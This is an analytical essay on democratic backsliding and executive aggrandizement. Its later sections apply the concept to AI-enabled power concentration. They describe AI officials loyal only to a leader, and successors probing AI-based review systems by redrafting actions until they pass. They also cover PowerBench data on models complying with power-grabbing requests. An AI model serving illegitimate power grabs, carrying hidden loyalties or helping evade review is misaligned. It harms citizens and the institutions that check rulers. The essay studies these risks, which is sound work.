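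Later researchers have counted erosion more directly. Brownlee and Miao tallied cases since 1920 and found that takeovers by elected executives had increased while military coups had declined, as Bermeo reports. Haggard and Kaufman's list of backsliding democracies had 16 entries in 2019, and Kaufman has since extended it to 24 using data through 2024. A cumulative list can only grow, so the eight additions are weaker evidence of a rise in erosion than they seem. The political scientist Susan Stokes used a different method and identified nearly the same countries, which gives more reason to trust the list.

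The largest recent counts come from V-Dem. Nord and colleagues find that 44 countries were "autocratizing" in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, while the number democratizing fell from 27 to 18. A country counts as autocratizing when small annual declines have added up to a substantial loss of democracy. The number of autocratizing countries peaked at 50 in 2021, but they warn against taking the fall since then as good news. Some countries left the list because autocracy had become stable there, as in Turkey, and the count for recent years may rise as small declines accumulate.

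The 44 countries in decline are not all cases of executive aggrandizement. Sixteen were already autocracies when their decline began. In others, such as Burkina Faso and Niger, coups caused much of the decline. In Peru, the legislature has gained power at the expense of a series of weak presidents. Still, Nord and colleagues describe aggrandizement as the typical process of the past 25 years, and their more specific findings support this. Between 2015 and 2025, legislative constraints on the executive weakened in 21 countries and strengthened in only four.

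It is fair to say that open coups have given way to erosion across the world as a whole, but in most individual countries erosion did not replace coups. Successful coups now happen mainly in very poor countries with armed conflicts. Kaufman's list of erosion cases includes some poor countries, such as Benin and Zambia, but also Hungary, Poland, Mexico, South Korea and the United States, where few people had expected a coup.

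### The dispute over measurement

Most of the evidence for a global decline in democracy depends on expert judgment. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked for the decline in facts that require little judgment, starting with how often governments lose elections. Leaders who pack election commissions and bully the press usually do so to stay in office, so if many more of them were succeeding, governing parties should be losing less often. But governing parties have lost at a roughly constant rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' margins have, if anything, shrunk.

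Researchers have also tested Bermeo's claim about aggrandizement. The share of countries whose constitutions limit a leader's terms has been flat in recent decades, and the shares with rules for dismissing or replacing a leader have risen slightly. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. The evidence on journalists is mixed. Governments have jailed more of them since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

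The election results are a serious challenge to talk of a worldwide collapse. The test of aggrandizement is much weaker, because a president can fill the constitutional court with loyalists and leave all of those written rules in place. It would have missed Turkey's 2010 amendments to judicial appointments. All 60 attempts to evade term limits took place in authoritarian or hybrid regimes, but a leader who has spent two terms weakening other checks may have turned a democracy into a hybrid regime before the limit applies.

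Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between objective measures and expert scores. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that objective measures miss, which is close to Bermeo's argument. Or experts may have become harsher, perhaps because the media now report so much on backsliding. Little and Meng think bias probably explains at least some of the gap. The V-Dem scholars Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They read Little and Meng as making the stronger claim that changing expert bias drives the appearance of decline.

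Freedom House's research director, Gorokhovskaia (2024), replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that her organization's ratings cover civil liberties as well as electoral competition. This is a fair point, because a government can silence critics for years and still lose an election. However, experts' judgments of those liberties could still be biased.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) took a third approach, between the other two, by using observable facts to predict the scores that existing democracy indices would give. It did find backsliding, but it began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested. The average level of democracy had either stagnated or declined modestly.

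Part of the disagreement is about how the data are presented. Levitsky and Way, in *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, point out that V-Dem's count of democracies fell only from 96 in 2017 to 90 in 2022, which was still about double the 44 in 1986. The gloomiest headlines use averages weighted by population, so they depend heavily on how experts score India. The same is true of V-Dem's 2026 report, in which the population-weighted average is back to its 1978 level, but the unweighted country average is back only to its 1995 level, after falling 10 percent from its 2012 peak. V-Dem counted 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but it recalculates past scores every year, so this number is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

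None of this refutes Bermeo, whose claim was about the methods used against democracies, not the world's average democracy score. Coups could decline and aggrandizement spread while that average stayed flat. Her article described the trends as a sign of "democracy's slow progress and not its demise". In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) agree with their critics that backsliding is happening in at least some countries.

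### Is the new mix less harmful?

Bermeo thought that open coups had given way to gradual erosion. She argued that erosion leaves some institutions standing, so opponents can still win elections, organize protests and use one institution to correct another. She also argued that when democracies did break down, the regimes that followed had become milder and shorter-lived.

For the first point, she cited two events from late 2015. Correa announced that he would not run again in Ecuador, and the Venezuelan opposition won a supermajority in the legislature. Ecuador's later record supports her point, as its liberal democracy score rose from 0.35 in 2008 to 0.45 by 2024, according to Kaufman. In Venezuela, however, the government kept control of the Supreme Court, which in 2017 moved to take over the legislature's powers. V-Dem now places Venezuela among the least democratic countries in the world.

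Bermeo's 2022 reply helps explain the difference. She suspected that the order in which leaders undermine institutions matters a great deal. If they bias the electoral laws or restrict civic groups before the next election, having several parties may not help much, and competition can even hurt by splitting the opposition. Venezuela fits a version of this idea, because Chávez's party had captured the court a decade before it lost the legislature. In Ecuador, the ruling party itself split after Correa left office. Nobody has yet tested Bermeo's idea systematically.

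Bermeo compared the regimes that followed democratic breakdowns from the 1950s to the 2000s. Over that time, the share that stayed undemocratic for at least five years fell, and their average Polity score over the first five years improved. She left open whether the change in how democracies broke down had caused this. Her data end in 2009, before most of the breakdowns that aggrandizement has produced. V-Dem dates Serbia's breakdown to 2014 and Hungary's to 2018, and both countries were still electoral autocracies at the end of 2025, well beyond the five years she measured.

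The claim that erosion is milder than a coup has held up better than the claim that it is shorter-lived. Burkina Faso and Niger became closed autocracies after their coups, with no multiparty elections for the executive, whereas Hungary and Serbia still held such elections. But Nicaragua also still holds multiparty elections under Daniel Ortega, and V-Dem ranks it near the bottom of the world for democracy.

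Brownlee and Miao estimate that 71 percent of eroding democracies survive, while Vanessa Boese and colleagues put the figure at 23 percent. Bermeo compared the two estimates to show how much depends on definitions and formulas. She also cited a comparison of five backsliding indicators whose average correlation with one another was only 0.33. More recent estimates of the survival rate fall between 23 and 71 percent.

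| Study | Cases | Share that survived as democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Brownlee and Miao | Backsliding since 1920 | 71% |
| Boese and colleagues | Episodes of decline since 1900 | 23% |
| Kaufman | 24 backsliding democracies, through 2024 | 50% |
| Nord and colleagues | 28 democracies whose decline was still under way in 2025 | 46% |

The last figure leaves out countries that have started to recover, such as Brazil and Poland, which makes survival look rarer. But eight of the thirteen survivors joined the list only in the past two years and may still break down. Kaufman's figure is also sensitive to single cases, since he counts India as an electoral autocracy in one table and as a surviving democracy in another. The studies disagree about causes too. Brownlee and Miao find that wealth protects democracies from breakdown, while Boese's group finds that wealth helps prevent backsliding from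 starting but makes no difference once backsliding has begun.

Even the lower estimates suggest that a case of erosion is less likely to end a democracy than a successful coup, which usually ends one at once. Erosion may still do more harm in total, because it happens in big and rich countries where coups are rare.

A leader's departure does not always undo the damage either. Kaufman compared twelve countries where leaders who had eroded democracy had left office. By 2024, only Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Moldova had matched or passed their earlier scores.

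Poland shows what can obstruct a recovery. Its score fell from 0.82 in 2014 to 0.44 in 2023, the year a coalition led by Donald Tusk defeated the governing Law and Justice party. A year later it had recovered only to 0.62. Judges and officials appointed under the old government still controlled the Constitutional Tribunal and the council that oversees the judiciary, and they blocked many of Tusk's reforms. In 2025 a candidate backed by Law and Justice narrowly won the presidency, which has the power to veto legislation. V-Dem still counts Poland among the countries that are democratizing.

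Orbán had the votes to rewrite Hungary's constitution, while Law and Justice never had enough to rewrite Poland's. Kaufman considers this a major reason why democracy broke down in Hungary but not in Poland. Ruling parties held at least 60 percent of the seats in eight of the twelve backsliding countries that he classes as having become authoritarian, compared with four of the ten that stayed democratic. V-Dem's latest scores predate Hungary's election of April 2026. Any government that wants to restore Hungary's courts and media has to deal with a constitution that Orbán's party wrote, a problem Tusk did not have in Poland.

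## What does the concept reveal about slow, deniable power concentration with AI?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites Bermeo's 2016 article and examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Most of it concerns sudden takeovers, for example by a leader who commands enough autonomous weapons to occupy the capital. A shorter part covers backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove checks and balances. This is close to executive aggrandizement, but the paper treats an executive coup as a possible last stage of backsliding, while Bermeo treats it as separate from aggrandizement.

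### Four routes from AI to backsliding

Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Forethought describes four ways AI could weaken this and other human limits on a leader without replacing any soldiers.

| What AI changes | Human check it weakens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement becomes cheap | Shortage of staff, which keeps governments from using all their legal powers | Some, from surveillance and policing systems already in use |
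| Loyal AI systems replace officials | Officials' ability to refuse, delay or report an order | Forecast |
| Leaders get better political strategy | Rivals' ability to anticipate and answer a leader's moves | Forecast |
| AI companies replace taxpayers as the main source of revenue | Governments' need for productive, contented citizens | Forecast, based on oil states |

Cheap AI labour might allow a tax office that can inspect only a few businesses a year to inspect every business that funds the opposition. The government would not need a new law, so opponents would have no bill to vote against.

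Some of the AI capacity needed to concentrate power slowly and deniably already exists. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including American licence-plate readers and British facial recognition vans. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, though they had expected these features to differ sharply between the two. Agencies reused administrative data for policing and political punishment, regulation had gaps, and users disregarded procedures meant to keep a human in control. Centralized systems could escape oversight, but so could systems split among many organizations, because nobody was clearly responsible for them.

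In these cases, AI helps states watch and punish people, but none shows an elected leader using it to weaken a court or win an election. Sania and colleagues could study only systems with enough public documentation.

The danger from loyal AI officials is more speculative. Human officials can refuse an improper order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist, but an AI system trained to put the president's instructions first would do none of these. Forethought imagines a popular president who installs such systems across the executive branch with minimal legal checks, despite resignations and press criticism. The courts allow it. The systems would be most dangerous inside bodies that are supposed to check the executive, such as electoral commissions, and the president could describe every step of installing them as an efficiency reform.

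A leader with sole access to highly capable AI could also use it to plan campaigns, find loopholes in constitutional safeguards and dismantle checks in ways that are easy to deny. Much of the danger comes from that access being exclusive, since rivals with equally good systems could look for the same loopholes and warn about them.

The argument about revenue relies on the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live off oil or diamonds to become less accountable to their citizens. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that oil supplies roughly 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong, which would be reassuring for today's democracies. But its lower dependence on oil may also explain it, in which case a democracy that drew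 nearly all its revenue from AI companies would have little protection.

Three of the four routes thus remain forecasts, and they assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and public administration. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range seen in the past.

### Speed and intent

Hadshar separates how fast AI-enabled power concentration happens from whether anyone intends it. Concentration is "emergent" when competition or economic change gives power to a few people without anyone setting out to gain it.

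| | Deliberate | Emergent |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A leader stages a coup with autonomous weapons | Highly persuasive AI spreads, and people quickly lose the ability to judge what is true |
| Gradual | An elected leader weakens checks one by one | Governments lose their reasons to serve citizens as AI companies come to supply most revenue |

Bermeo does not ask about a leader's motives, but executive aggrandizement still requires someone to pass a law or sign a decree. The concept is therefore a poor guide to concentration of power that emerges without any such act, even when it is slow and legal.

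In one scenario that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, the United States still holds elections, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Nobody packs a court or closes a newspaper, so counting weakened courts and election commissions would barely detect this concentration of power.

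In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs say a country or company might gain an AI advantage gradually, rapidly when its AI starts improving itself, or instantly by hacking or seizing a system. They call concentration extreme only if it severely disempowers most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Bermeo's concept has no such threshold and covers many changes that a later government could undo.

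### Review systems that a later government can learn

A government that doesn't want to weaken democracy could still leave its successor the means to do so. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) cites Bermeo and builds a formal model of "within-form erosion", in which a leader weakens constraints through actions that each pass official review.

Language models give uncertain answers, so an agency that uses them to review proposed actions needs thresholds, standard reasons and records before it can act on the results. Together, these sort each action into "pass" or "flag". The records make blatant lawbreaking easier to spot. But many actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal, and insiders can learn from a stable review process which of these they can get away with. A later government can draft an action, see whether the system flags it, and change the wording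 or the order of the steps until it passes.

Peterson gives the example of an executive who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents. With human staff, the executive has to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively and justify their decisions consistently, and any of them may leak the plan. An AI-based process can write the justifications itself, and a successful trick can be repeated across thousands of cases.

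In the simplest version of the model, the chance that an autocratic successor succeeds in this way is

p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs))

where:

- p is the probability of successful within-form erosion, given that an autocrat has taken office
- μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists even without standardized AI review
- η is the extra vulnerability for each unit of x times s, which good safeguards reduce
- x is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review
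- s is codification, or how standardized and repeatable the review is, from 0 to 1
- exp is the exponential function

The sum μ₀ + ηxs works like the average number of successful moves an autocrat would make, and exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs)) is the chance of making none.

Suppose μ₀ is 0.05 and η is 1. If a fifth of decisions go through a half-standardized process (x = 0.2, s = 0.5), the sum is 0.15 and p is about 14 percent. If the government later expands the system to x = 0.8 and s = 0.9, the sum is 0.77 and p is about 54 percent. Safeguards that halved η would lower p to about 34 percent. These numbers are invented, and Peterson has not fitted the model to data. The example shows how the risk could grow, but not how large it is in any real country.

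Standardization also protects against open abuse, so its overall effect can change direction. Suppose x stays at 0.8 and open abuse would succeed 60 percent of the time with no standardization, 20 percent at s = 0.5 and 15 percent at s = 0.9. The autocrat's chance of succeeding by one method or the other falls from 62 percent to 49 percent, then rises to 61 percent. Early standardization stops most open abuse, and later rounds mainly help insiders learn what passes. Peterson allows that the reversal may never happen if clearer rules shrink the legally contested area fast enough.

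Peterson proposes keeping the records but making the system harder to learn from, which requires three safeguards. Limited access would restrict how many drafts political leaders can run through the review. Separating testing from deployment would make it harder for them to turn the review's feedback into policy. Fast remedies would let courts or other bodies reverse a harmful action before it does lasting damage. All three depend on institutions that an aggrandizing leader would try to capture.

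Within-form erosion, which leaves the formal rules in place, could be even harder to notice than what happened in Turkey or Ecuador. Erdoğan and Correa changed the rules through laws and referendums that everyone could read, whereas thousands of selective licensing or audit decisions involve no public vote. Bermeo's strict definition requires a vote or a legal decree, so some of these decisions would fall outside it.

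### Do current AI models refuse to help?

If officials rely on commercial AI models, a model that refuses improper requests could replace part of the check that human staff now provide. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 models, half American and half Chinese, refuse requests that would shift power. In a third of the 576 requests, all written in English, the user wanted to take power from someone else.

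The models refused 23.6 percent of these power-grabbing requests. They refused 14.5 percent of requests that would take power from another party without giving it to the user, and 3.1 percent of those that would give the user power without taking it from anyone. Among power grabs, they refused 13.8 percent of requests that would take power from an individual and 41.3 percent of those that would take it from a society.

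A low refusal rate is not necessarily a fault, because none of the requests involved illegal means and some power grabs are ordinary ambitions, such as winning a promotion that displaces a boss. Martorell and colleagues also counted partial help as help and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary check of eight models, turning reasoning on lowered refusals on average.

Each PowerBench request was a single message that gave an aim but no method. An aggrandizing leader would more likely ask for a series of lawful methods without stating the aim. For example, an aide might ask for a new retirement age for judges one week and a redrawn district map the next. PowerBench does not test such a series. Its results suggest that models might refuse requests to move against one judge or editor at a time less often than requests that openly target a whole society, but Martorell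 and colleagues did not test that either.

Forethought anticipated part of the problem, noting that some steps towards a coup look like legal activities such as lobbying, and that a pattern of misuse may become visible only over many sessions. It therefore recommends that AI developers train models to refuse, and also keep logs and review them later, taking into account each user's role and duties.

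### Would a legality test catch aggrandizement?

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI also opposes concentrating control of AI in a few hands. But it does not want models to pursue humanity's benefit on their own judgement. It wants them to follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI justifies this by the value it places on human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

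Forethought recommends requiring AI to obey the law, which would help against executive coups. A model that followed this rule should have refused to draft Castillo's decree dissolving Peru's Congress. But it would have had little reason to refuse help with drafting Turkey's 2010 amendments, which voters approved in a referendum. Aggrandizement is lawful by Bermeo's definition, so a test of legality alone will miss most of it. Forethought recognizes this gap and proposes further rules, including one against using government AI for partisan interests.

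A test of legitimacy could catch more, but it is harder to apply. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that many parts of Anthropic's constitution offer broad principles rather than clear rules. Forethought considers several ways to settle unclear cases and finds a danger in each. If models follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, those writers gain too much power. If models defer completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If models interpret the text for themselves, they may accept a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought most firmly recommends testing models on a very large number of borderline cases.

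There is also a democratic objection. A Lawfare article raises the question of where a company gets the authority to write a constitution, since constitutions normally limit rulers to protect the ruled. A model that refused to help a parliamentary majority reform the courts would act as an unelected check on elected politicians, and a leader could attack it much as the AKP attacked Turkey's "deep state".

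A narrower rule might work better. Models could help draft most legislation but be more careful with changes that give a leader new power over courts, the press or election officials, especially when the same bill reduces oversight. Models could still explain such a bill's effects to anyone who asked, including the opposition.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The leaders Bermeo describes win an election before they weaken checks on their power, and they use that mandate to defend each step. The heads of AI companies have no such mandate. They could gain power through wealth, government contracts or control of systems that a state depends on, and voters could not remove them. But their critics would not have to justify opposing an elected leader.

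Stead and Hobbs see a similarity between companies and states. A chief executive has needed the support of a board and senior managers, much as a head of state has needed officers and officials, and loyal AI systems could make both groups less necessary. Bermeo's concept can therefore help describe how an executive might accumulate power step by step. It is less suited to an executive who secretly trains government AI to obey private orders, because using that control to take over the state would be much closer to a coup.

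AI could also shorten the process. 80,000 Hours warns that change could become so fast that elections come too rarely to have much influence. Aggrandizement has not always been slow, as it was not in Hungary in 2010, but AI can speed up only parts of it. An AI system might draft a hundred bills overnight, but parliament would still have to pass them, and the leader would still have to wait for judges' terms to end. A leader who works through administrative decisions, as in Peterson's model, would face fewer of these delays.

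The most serious difference is that power concentrated with AI may be harder to reverse. Bermeo took some comfort that gradual erosion leaves opponents with institutions they can use, although the record of recovery is mixed. Those institutions depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, like the Peruvian officers who would not support Castillo. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if AI did all the work and all the fighting. An AI-run government might also preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death.

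However, automation could make some recoveries easier, because a new government might be able to retrain AI officials quickly. Tusk could not do this with the judges and officials he inherited in Poland. An opposition party would first have to win office and gain control of the systems. Even then, Peterson expects governments to undo only part of what they inherit, because rebuilding an administration is expensive.

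AI can also strengthen a leader's opponents. 80,000 Hours notes that competition between companies may keep capable models widely available, and that AI could make government more transparent and direct democracy more practical. If developers do not release strategic AI tools to the public, Forethought wants legislators from several parties, auditors and journalists to have access to the same tools as the head of state. It also wants independent auditors to search AI systems for hidden loyalties.

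Such tools might have helped during Erdoğan's early rush of legislation in Turkey. An opposition party could have used AI to read every bill and identify those that gave the government power over judges or journalists. The party would still have needed a free press to publish the results and voters willing to act on them.
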